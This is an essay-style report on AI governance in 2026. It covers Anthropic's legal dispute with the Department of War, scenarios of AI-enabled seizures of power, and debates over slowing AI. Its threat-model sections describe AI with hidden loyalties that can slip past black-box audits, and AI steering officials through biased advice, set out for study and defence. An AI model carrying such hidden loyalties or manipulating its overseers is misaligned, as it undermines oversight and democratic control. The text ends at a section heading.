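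The attorneys general succeeded partly because of timing. OpenAI wanted a statement that they would not object to its restructuring, and SoftBank's money depended on the restructuring going through. The attorneys general therefore had a lot of leverage then and would have less later. Governments that want a public share of AI, or a right to overrule its developers, are likely to get better terms while the companies still need permits for datacentres, access to stock markets and public contracts.

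## Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War

In 2025 two attorneys general used their leverage over OpenAI to impose conditions on the company. That autumn the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, began using its leverage over Anthropic to get restrictions lifted on the company's model, Claude. Anthropic would not let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human involvement, while the department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the government tried to cut it off from every federal agency and defence contractor.

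### The two uses

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave the Department of War looser terms than ordinary customers, allowing it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, later said on television that Anthropic forbids weapons development. But RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic permitted.

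A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet do this reliably and that mistakes could be very serious. This objection may no longer apply as models improve.

The objection to domestic surveillance gets stronger as models improve. Suppose an agency may lawfully buy phone-location records and read public posts, and an analyst needs an hour to profile one person from them. Profiling 260 million adults would take 130,000 analysts a year at 2,000 hours each. Legislators had little reason to forbid something no agency had the staff to do. With AI the agency might do it cheaply, and "all lawful uses" would cover it unless a court or Congress prohibited it.

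Anthropic's two limits were contract terms. The company could not see the department's prompts, and it could not change or switch off a model once the department had it. But Claude's training also makes it refuse some requests, whatever the contract permits. An officer can break a contract in an emergency and argue about it afterwards, but if the model refuses a task, the task is left undone. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted descriptions of violence. Anthropic built a separate version, Claude Gov, for national security work.

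### From negotiation to blacklist

The department said it would put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools, only if Anthropic accepted "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

Amodei and Michael exchanged draft terms from December until March. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an overseas operation, which media reports identify as the capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

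On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the department's terms. Otherwise he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The government then took three measures:

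- On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments that relied on it.
- About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with defence.
- On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and his department soon ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

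The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

OpenAI announced a deal with the department on the day of the break. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Amodei was not a neutral judge of a competitor, but Hegseth had told him that the department's other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and after the January order any company seeking a new contract could expect to face the same demand.

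### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth sent Anthropic two letters that relied on different laws, according to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Anthropic challenged one letter in San Francisco and the other in Washington.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
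| Risk covered | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation of a product by "any person" |
| Measures at issue | Trump's order, the ban on contractors and the designation | Exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain |
| Free speech | The government retaliated | The government acted over a contract |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August | The department won 2–1 on 25 September |

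In San Francisco, the government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael. He had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. The government's lawyers later backed away from this claim, because Anthropic has no access to its models after delivering them. They still argued that Anthropic might secretly change a future model before handing it over. But they conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other developer's, which left only their claim that they could not trust the company. Their evidence was largely that Anthropic had criticised the department in public.

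Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that an open disagreement about contract terms is not sabotage. The government conceded that no law authorised banning contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW*. Lin added that the department was free to buy AI from another supplier.

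The appeals court in Washington applied a broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that a company manipulates how its model works when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, even if it does so openly and for good reasons. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Her reading seems more natural, since almost every software company limits what its product will do. Under the majority's reading, OpenAI's safety layer could also be a supply chain risk.

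The judges also disagreed about the government's motive. In the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas points out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and still won a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and that the department acted only when the talks failed. Lin answered the same argument by saying that Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a risk, and that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement.

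The dates don't settle this, because Amodei rejected the terms and criticised them in the same statement. The scope of the measures is better evidence. Fear of unreliable software explains why the department would keep Claude out of its own systems, but not why a company that sells boots to the army should be barred from using Claude for its payroll. Only the San Francisco case involved the ban on unrelated business, so both courts could be right about the measures before them. The Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

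On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence, and the request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

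For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Contractors may still use it in other work, and other federal agencies may still buy it.

### The case for leaving the decision to government

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Americans can vote out a president but not Amodei. If a company could decide which lawful operations the armed forces carry out, it would hold a public power that nobody had given it. A different company might use the same power to stop the armed forces from defending an ally its owners disliked, or to punish a government that planned to tax it.

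Anthropic had less power than this. It had set its limits in advance and could neither see nor stop what the department did with Claude, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought any other role in operations. But if Michael's account of the December meeting is accurate, an officer who needed an exception during an attack would have had to wait for Anthropic's permission. That would have given the company a veto in practice, even if the department had agreed to it by contract.

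Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. A government that can buy a similar model elsewhere has lost little of its freedom to decide, so the democratic argument justifies ending the contract, which Lin accepted, but not trying to drive away the company's other customers. The argument would be much stronger against a developer with no close competitor, since its refusal would leave the government without the capability.

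The "lawful" standard is also less democratic than it sounds, because the department's own lawyers usually decide first whether an operation is lawful, and courts seldom hear about secret programmes. Congress could vote on both of Anthropic's limits. A statute would answer the objection about unelected executives better than a contract with Anthropic or an order from Hegseth, and it would bind every supplier.

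### The case for letting a company refuse

The opposing argument is that when the law lags behind a technology, its maker may be one of the few people able to object in time. The surveillance example shows how such a gap can arise. In China, police purchases of facial recognition weakened later protests. Soldiers and officials who refuse orders provide a similar check, though they far outnumber frontier developers.

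The government still had an AI supplier after Anthropic refused, because OpenAI had signed by the end of the day. The government needs only one willing company. Suppose four companies have good enough models and each independently has a 1/2 chance of refusing a particular use. The chance that all four refuse is (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. If seeing one company punished lowers each company's chance of refusing to 1/4, the chance that all four refuse falls to about 0.4%. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

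However, replacing a supplier takes time. Anthropic's security clearance took 18 months of vetting, and the department gave itself six months to remove Claude. It still used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic's refusal also brought the disagreement before judges, journalists and Congress. The public would not have known about it if Anthropic had quietly agreed. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If enough of these employees also refused to do such work, their employers would find it harder to take Anthropic's place.

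A company's refusal can delay a government and expose what the government wants, but it probably cannot stop a determined one. It also protects only the people the company chooses to protect. Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance covers Americans, and its terms let the department use Claude to analyse intelligence on people in other countries. Nobody in those countries had a say in the terms, and Anthropic could change them without asking anyone.

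### Who depends on whom

Anthropic could afford to lose the contract. It was worth at most $200 million over two years, and $100 million a year is about 0.15% of the $65 billion in annualized revenue that Reuters reported for the end of July. Investors provide far more. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. That is about 400 times the contract's maximum value, and OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in March was about 600 times that value. These figures do not compare total budgets, because the department has other AI contracts, but they show that a frontier developer can survive without this customer.

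The wider ban was much more dangerous to Anthropic. The company told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, because it might lose half or more of its business with defence contractors and similar clients. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company in alarm. The government's leverage came mostly from its power over other companies, and Lin's ruling removed much of that leverage.

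The government depended on Anthropic too. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" in the meeting where he threatened the company. In April, weeks after the designation, White House officials met Amodei to discuss Mythos, a new Anthropic model especially good at finding security flaws in software. News reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. One part of the government wanted Anthropic's newest model while another was calling the company a threat, so neither the government nor Anthropic could easily break off relations.

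Competition between developers reduces the government's dependence on any one of them, but also gives their owners a reason to seek influence. In September Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a panel that advises the department on new military technology. He named Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, as one of its leaders. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that three watchdog groups have sued over the panel's secrecy and possible conflicts of interest. A developer that accepts the department's terms may therefore gain a say in defence policy, and voters would find that influence harder to see than Anthropic's refusal.

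## The scenario of a seizure of power with AI

When Anthropic refused the Department of War's terms, the department still needed people to carry out its orders and another company to supply a model. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let one person or a small group seize control of a government, even in an established democracy, because they would need fewer people to help them. Hadshar also wrote 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, on the wider danger that a handful of people end up making all the important decisions about the future. Nobody has seized a country with AI, so the argument depends on what limits the powerful today and whether AI would remove those limits.

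### Why power needs people

Power is unequal today, but no person or group has most of it. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of world income, and Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in about 0.6%. Nearly six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but over two billion live in electoral democracies.

The central premise is that seizing and holding power takes many people's cooperation. Even large nonpolitical undertakings need a huge workforce. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. Employees don't have to share their leaders' goals, but enough of them must find the work acceptable. If AI systems did the work, leaders would no longer have to persuade workers.

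Suppose an illegal plan needs 500 officers and officials, and each has a 1% chance of refusing or warning the public. If they decide independently, the chance that all 500 cooperate is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If AI did most of the work, so that the plan needed only five people, the chance would be about 95%.

People watch what others do, and a small force can succeed if everyone else stays out of the way. According to 80,000 Hours, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and only ten soldiers carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. Taking power may therefore need less active help than the premise suggests, but keeping it needs much more, because somebody has to collect taxes, police the streets and run the power stations. AI workers might therefore matter more after a coup than during it.

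Some of this replacement has begun. *From Democracies to Autocracies* describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of mass surveillance, and Chinese police departments hired fewer officers after they bought facial recognition. But no government has come close to replacing its army or civil service.

Unlike human workers, a million copies of one AI model are likely to respond to an order in much the same way. If the model obeys unlawful orders, every copy may obey them, and if it reliably refuses, the whole workforce refuses. The outcome would then depend a great deal on how the developer trained the model and who could change it afterwards.

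### Loyal systems, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are concerned with three routes to a seizure of power, one of which is AI that is openly loyal to an office-holder. A soldier can refuse an unlawful order, but a military AI system might obey the president or a general regardless of the law. Nobody would need to hide this loyalty, and officials might even ask for it for an innocent reason, such as worrying that a system that questions orders would hesitate in battle.

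Another route is a hidden loyalty, where a model appears to work normally but favours the interests of a company's leaders, a foreign government or someone else with access to its training. AI systems that help to build their successors might pass the loyalty on to them, and governments and armed forces would then adopt those models without knowing about it. The danger is greatest when many institutions rely on the same developer.

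The remaining route is exclusive access to systems much stronger than anyone else's. A group with such systems might out-plan and out-argue every institution that could stop it. A group could gain this access if AI that improves AI led to very rapid progress, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Companies already use models they have not released, including the one that wrote OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts. A lead of a few months gives a company little political power at today's pace, but might give much more if AI progressed many times faster.

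These routes can also combine. A company far ahead of its rivals could more easily hide a loyalty in its AI, because nobody else would have AI good enough to find it.

All three require institutions to hand over important work to AI. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that a G20 country will field a lethal weapon with no human in the loop by 2030 at 30%, according to 80,000 Hours. Even if one did, a single type of weapon would fall far short of an automated army. Anyone who seized one government would also still face all the others.

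### How money and information could add to it

A group might also become so rich that it could ignore existing institutions. About half of world output, some $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. If AI did most of that work and one developer had no serious competitor, even part of this sum would make the developer far richer than any company in history. Governments that relied on taxes from the developer would have reason to please it, just as governments that rely on oil revenue have reason to please oil companies.

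In theory, one country could outgrow the rest of the world. If a country with a quarter of world output grew by 20% a year while all other countries together grew by 3%, it would have half of world output after about seven years, and 99% about thirty years after that. But it would have to keep its technology from spreading all that time, probably by giving up much of its foreign trade. Its leaders would also have to trust one another not to use the technology to gain similar dominance within the country. 80,000 Hours considers this outcome possible but speculative.

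People who see that they are losing power normally organise to resist, so anyone gathering power has a reason to keep them confused or uninformed. AI companies and governments may develop their best systems in secret, and events may move too fast for anyone without such a system to follow. People may rely on AI advisers that favour the company that made them, intentionally or not, and lobbyists could use AI to tailor their persuasion to each legislator. 80,000 Hours calls this kind of confusion the least studied part of the problem and doubts that it would be enough by itself for a seizure of power. It is also unclear how easily AI can manipulate people who know they are dealing with a lobbyist.

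### Apex AI and the Oversight Council

80,000 Hours illustrates the danger with an invented American company called Apex AI. The table lists the main events beside some of the assumptions they require.

| Year | What happens | What also has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Apex's AI becomes as good at AI research as human scientists, and its models improve very quickly | Shortages of chips or slow experiments don't hold the research back |
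| From 2029 | Competitors, some of them Chinese, are only months behind. The US government puts all American AI development under a classified Oversight Council | Congress, the courts and the other companies accept this |
| From 2029 | Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and supplies its security systems, data analysis and AI advisers | The other six members don't insist on a second supplier |
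| 2032 | AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers | Businesses and government automate a large part of the economy in about three years |
| 2032 | The president wants to stop Apex from merging with a rival, which would give it 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's models predict economic collapse, and the proposal dies | The models favour Apex, and nobody outside the company can detect it |
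| 2035 | The American economy has tripled while others have stagnated | Other countries can't copy, buy or steal the technology |
| 2035 | Executives at Apex and its partner steer every major decision through the advice their AI systems give | The executives stay united, the systems keep serving them, and no court or election reverses the arrangement |

Tripling an economy between 2029 and 2035 takes growth of about 20% a year, the rate in Amodei's dream scenario for poor countries starting from a low base. If each of the seven assumptions had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole story would have a 21% chance of happening. At 50% each, the chance would be less than 1%. These figures apply to one detailed story, and power might become just as concentrated in some other way. 80,000 Hours presents the story as an illustration, not a forecast.

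Nobody in the story stages a coup. By 2035 the executives could take over the council by force, but they don't need to because they already get what they want. The decisive step comes much earlier, when the government creates a secret council advised by a single company. At that point, most people still have jobs and Congress could still object. If two competing companies had advised the council, the president might have had a second opinion on the merger.

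Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, divide the danger into three parts. A small group has to acquire power through AI, use it to disempower most people, and entrench it so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The Apex story explains the first two parts in some detail, but it ends in 2035 without explaining why the arrangement would last.

That gap matters because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out, concentration of power alone does not establish catastrophe. The paper requires separate evidence for each step, so proof that AI can do research would not show that a government would create such a council. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if humanity loses both its influence over the long-term future and every realistic way of regaining it. If a court could still break up Apex in 2036, the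 story would describe a very powerful company but not permanent disempowerment.

### Whether power would stay distributed

Competition might prevent a seizure of power. If several developers have models of similar quality, no single company can dictate terms, and ordinary people can use good AI to understand and resist what the powerful are doing. An intelligence explosion may never happen, or it may end quickly enough for other developers to catch up. Smaller companies could also compete more easily if progress came less from expensive training and more from giving a model extra computing time when someone uses it.

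But competition between developers depends on suppliers that face much less competition. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of computing capacity for AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, finds that concentration increases from the models towards their inputs. A comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, warns that incumbents can squeeze out new laboratories through exclusive supply deals, bundling and lawsuits.

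These figures show that the industry is hard to enter, but not that one group is about to control it. A chip maker benefits from many customers, so it has a reason to keep several developers in business. The greater weakness of this objection is that commercial competition does nothing to stop a head of state from taking personal control of military AI, since every supplier could be required to deliver systems that obey that person.

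The historical record is also reassuring. Mature democracies have had almost no coups, and elected governments seldom slide all the way into dictatorship. 80,000 Hours replies that this record comes from a world in which a coup needs many people's support, and that AI could remove that need. The reply is a good one for a country that has already automated its army and police, but it is weaker for the next few years, while governments still rely on soldiers and officials who can refuse to take part.

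People who want to seize power may hesitate to rely on AI that could turn on them. Better alignment would weaken this deterrent, because a system that reliably does what its owner wants is more useful for a coup. Alignment research could therefore reduce the danger from AI acting on its own while making it easier for people to seize power, unless developers also trained systems to respect legal limits.

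The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, fears that concentration of power could be the default path but denies that it is inevitable. In *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026), he compares today's AI with the large, expensive IBM computers of the 1960s, which many on the left associated with the military. Hobbyists in California wanted cheap machines that people could own, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer. Barak admits that AI is moving in the opposite direction, towards ever larger datacentres. But he argues that greater computing power doesn't determine who controls it, since voters and legislators can choose to give up some efficiency to keep their autonomy.

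The comparison shows that a centralised technology can spread, but the hobbyists succeeded in large part because chips got cheaper. If the best AI remains very expensive, people would have to defend wider access through law. Barak is more convincing about the politics of fear. He writes that there really were Soviet spies in the McCarthy period and terrorists in Edward Snowden's time, but that people later decided the loss of liberty had not been worth it. In the Apex story, the government likewise creates the council, and later accepts the merger, because it fears China.

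### Whether concentration could be worth it

Some people might accept concentrated power because it could reduce other dangers. A single developer would have no competitors to race and so less reason to neglect safety. If one country held all the power, wars between great powers would end. Fewer people would have access to AI that could help them make biological weapons.

80,000 Hours replies that regulation, international agreements and better technical safeguards could reduce the same dangers without a dictator. It adds that the struggle to become the only power might cause a war or a reckless race, and that some measures help with both problems. An audit for tampering, for example, can reveal an AI's hidden loyalty to a plotter as well as goals the AI acquired by accident. Even so, 80,000 Hours says it's unclear whether concentrating power would reduce or increase the other risks from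 AI overall.

Life under a small ruling group might also be comfortable. AI could produce so much wealth that everyone could live better than the richest people do now, at little cost to the rulers. Autocrats repress people partly to stay in power, so a ruler who could never lose power would have less reason to censor or torture anyone. This outcome would be an enormous systemic change in the broad sense and the worst possible one in the narrow sense.

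The comfort would last only as long as the rulers wanted it to, because with a loyal automated army they would not need to fear a revolt. People willing to seize power may also be unusually selfish or cruel. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the Khmer Rouge, who killed a quarter of all Cambodians in four years. Even kind rulers could make permanent mistakes. If a small group in Victorian Britain had gained this kind of control, its views on empire and women might still be law.

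### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Most of the proposed safeguards try to restore the checks that human workers now provide, or to stop anyone from gaining sole control in the first place:

- Developers could train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power, whoever asks.
- Independent auditors could examine models for hidden loyalties, and stricter security inside companies could stop anyone from tampering with the training.
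- Companies could share their best systems with legislatures and trusted auditors when a public release would be too dangerous.
- Governments could write contracts that leave no company or official with sole control, and democracies outside the United States could build their own datacentres.
- Laws could require companies to disclose what their systems can do and how they use them, and protect employees who report wrongdoing.

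Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, sent 576 requests involving power to 12 American and 12 Chinese models and measured how often they refused. On average, the models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of requests to reduce someone else's power, and 23.6% of requests to take that power for the user. Refusals of requests to take power rose from 13.8% when one individual would lose it to 41.3% when a whole society would.

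The models therefore responded to how many people would be harmed, but they still helped with more than half of the requests to take power from a society. Average refusal rates varied greatly between models, from 1.3% to 35.2%, though these averages include a set of requests unrelated to power. A strict rule at one company therefore does little if a plotter can use another company's model. The user's existing power made no detectable difference within any one type of request, and only a small one when Martorell and colleagues combined the types. That is a concern if the main danger comes from someone who already holds high office.

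These results suggest that refusals are too inconsistent to rely on as the main safeguard, but they don't measure how often a model would help with a coup. Each request was a single message that named no method, and the settings included offices and works of fiction as well as governments. Some requests may have deserved help, since a candidate who defeats an incumbent also takes power from someone. Martorell and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have changed the answers.

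The evidence on audits is mixed too. Researchers have deliberately given models hidden objectives, which 80,000 Hours describes as basic and easy to detect, but *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that outside testing can miss a narrow loyalty. Auditors might do better if they could inspect the training data and the model's internal workings, but companies may not let them.

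The law could also discourage developers from training models to refuse unlawful orders. In Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, the appeals court in Washington treated training a model to refuse certain tasks as a form of manipulation. Under that reading, a developer might risk exclusion from military contracts for such training unless the department asked for it. Legislators could remove this risk by requiring every supplier to train its models to refuse unlawful orders.

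There is hardly any direct evidence that the other safeguards work. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people who had worked on the problem, and as of September 2025 it knew of only one public round of grants, worth $4 million. Countries have long used whistleblower laws and divided command, but only with human soldiers and officials.

Safeguards could also backfire. Publicity might give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or convince each side that it must do so before the other does. A measure that protects against one group can also strengthen another. For example, closer government oversight can make a coup by a company harder but one by officials easier. For this reason, 80,000 Hours favours work that is difficult to misuse, such as audits and transparency, over detailed accounts of how a seizure might happen. It also advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now instead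 of working on it directly.

### Why the order of reform matters more with AI

Political reform in Britain could succeed even decades after the first cotton mills because employers and the state still needed people. Stead and Hobbs describe several ways AI could prevent such late reform. A leader with loyal AI systems would not need the generals and senior officials who can now remove him, and strikes would lose their force. Foreign rivals might be too far behind to apply pressure. AI systems could carry on enforcing a dictator's wishes after his death, whereas human successors often change course. A society that depended on those systems for food and electricity could not simply switch them off.

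Suppose there were a 3% chance of such a lock-in each year. If reform took 20 years, there would be a 54% chance that no lock-in had happened by then. If it took 80 years, roughly the time between the early cotton mills and the first votes for urban working men, the chance would be 9%. Nobody knows the true yearly risk, and it could be close to zero while governments still rely on people. But even a small risk changes the argument, because waiting could then prevent reform as well as postpone its benefits.

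As with oil, this is a reason to put political protections in place early, but not to change who owns the technology first. The most urgent questions are who can give orders to military AI, who can inspect it and whether a court can overrule its commander. An existing democracy could settle these without nationalising a company, and a new government would still have to settle them even if it nationalised every developer.

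Uncertainty about who will win is another reason to act early. A Forethought researcher who posts as finm argues in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026) that some agreements work only while nobody knows the outcome, just as a homeowner can't buy insurance once lightning has struck. Two countries that each have an even chance of leading in AI might both promise to share the gains. Once one is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to sign. They would still need a way to make the winner keep the promise, which is the problem OpenAI's profit cap ran into.

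Acting early can also go wrong if the reform concentrates power. The printing press helped move power from the church to city merchants, and Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that it spread because no political authority was strong enough to prevent it. Modern states are much stronger and could keep a technology like AI to themselves. Barak doubts that people can reach a decentralised future by centralised means. A government that took over all AI development to prevent a private seizure of power would have the control it was trying to deny to others. The law creating that control would therefore have to set a deadline for ending it and name an outside body that can enforce the deadline.

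## Governance first or technical progress first: the attempts to slow AI in 2026

Another drawback of early reform is that people have to decide before they know much about the technology. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car thought the car's most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

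Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer decisions they can easily correct, keep alternatives available, avoid enormous commitments and watch for signs of error. AI developers can test a model before they release it, so they learn about some harms while they can still prevent them. But they can't learn from these tests what will happen after millions of people have arranged their work around the model.

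In a 2002 paper on existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up useful ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. For example, a government could pay for vaccines and disease monitoring before research that makes viruses easier to engineer. Even if both arrived eventually, people would be safer if the protection came first.

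The difficulty is that the same research can advance both AI safety and commercial AI. Methods for training language models to follow instructions came partly from alignment research, and they also made chatbots good enough to sell.

### When it pays to wait

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models how fast a society should adopt a technology that raises productivity wherever people use it but may cause a disaster. After a disaster, only some sectors can return to the old technology.

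Each year without a disaster makes it more likely that the technology is safe. Say there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology has a 30% chance of causing a disaster in any year. After one quiet year, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) = 0.15

After five quiet years, it is 4%. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore conclude that adoption should start slowly and speed up later, and that sectors where harm would be severe or permanent should wait longest. They also find that if the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, people should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. Private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage.

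These conclusions are about adoption, while the campaign of 2026 was mostly about development. The model also assumes that someone can set the pace, and that small disasters will provide warning before a very large one.

A simpler calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. A government is deciding whether to hold back a new AI system for a year of testing. If the system turns out to be dangerous, it will do $50 trillion of permanent damage, and the tests have an 80% chance of preventing this. The net benefit of waiting is

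chance of permanent harm × 0.8 × $50 trillion − cost of delay

| Chance of permanent harm | Cost of a year's delay | Net benefit of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 trillion | −$0.6 trillion | Go ahead |
| 5% | $1 trillion | +$1 trillion | Wait |
| 5% | $3 trillion | −$1 trillion | Go ahead |
| 10% | $3 trillion | +$1 trillion | Wait |

If the country could repair the damage for $5 trillion, waiting would not be worthwhile in any of these cases. If instead there were an even chance that a foreign developer would cause the same harm anyway, the tests would prevent it only 40% of the time, and the case in the second row would break even.

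Developers have named much higher risks than these. Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). But his estimate covers the whole future of AI, and a year's pause might prevent only a small part of that risk. A pause is most useful if people spend the time learning something or building protections.

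### What should come first

The argument for governance first starts with competition. If five equally careless developers together create a 10% risk of disaster, one that stops alone gives up its business and reduces the risk only to about 8%. Each developer can therefore think it is behaving responsibly while the race remains reckless. The policy researchers Sharma and Monalisa ask why companies competing for capital should be the ones to decide how fast to develop AI. Citizens can vote out a government, but they can't see or influence most decisions inside an AI company. This is a good reason for public rules, although it assumes that a government wants to make them.

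Other people would put alignment research first, because a law that requires safe AI achieves little if nobody knows how to build it. The work is also getting harder. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight becomes more difficult as models become more powerful. But solving alignment would not settle whose goals the systems pursue. Researchers who want to finish before much stronger models arrive also need somebody to slow the development of those models, so putting alignment first often requires governance anyway.

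Those who want rapid progress argue that delay would lead to preventable deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If AI on the scale of Amodei's forecast could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths. The number depends on what a government slows. Hospitals could still use existing models during a pause in automated AI research, but the pause would delay any cure that needs a better model.

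Many of them also fear that China would overtake a country that slowed down. In January, Semafor reported that Amodei believed democracies must move quickly enough to stay ahead of autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. How long democracies can pause without falling behind depends on how far ahead they are. If American developers are nine months ahead, they would still be three months ahead after a six-month pause, but a two-year pause would leave them far behind unless China paused too.

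Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up and supports a temporary global pause, told Common Dreams that China is also worried about existential risk and that it is too early to give up on an agreement. American policy was inconsistent. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 AI chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of the chips it had been cleared to sell. But a government so worried about China's progress could have refused to approve the sales before it rejected limits on its own developers.

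Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is more concerned about who will have access. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that in an August essay he rejected the argument that AI is so dangerous that it must be kept in very few hands. He would give everyone superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Wide access would help people check what governments and companies are doing. But users of Meta's system don't decide how Meta trains it, and Meta can change the terms. Zuckerberg also has a commercial interest in billions of people using AI.

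### From the July breach to the September accord

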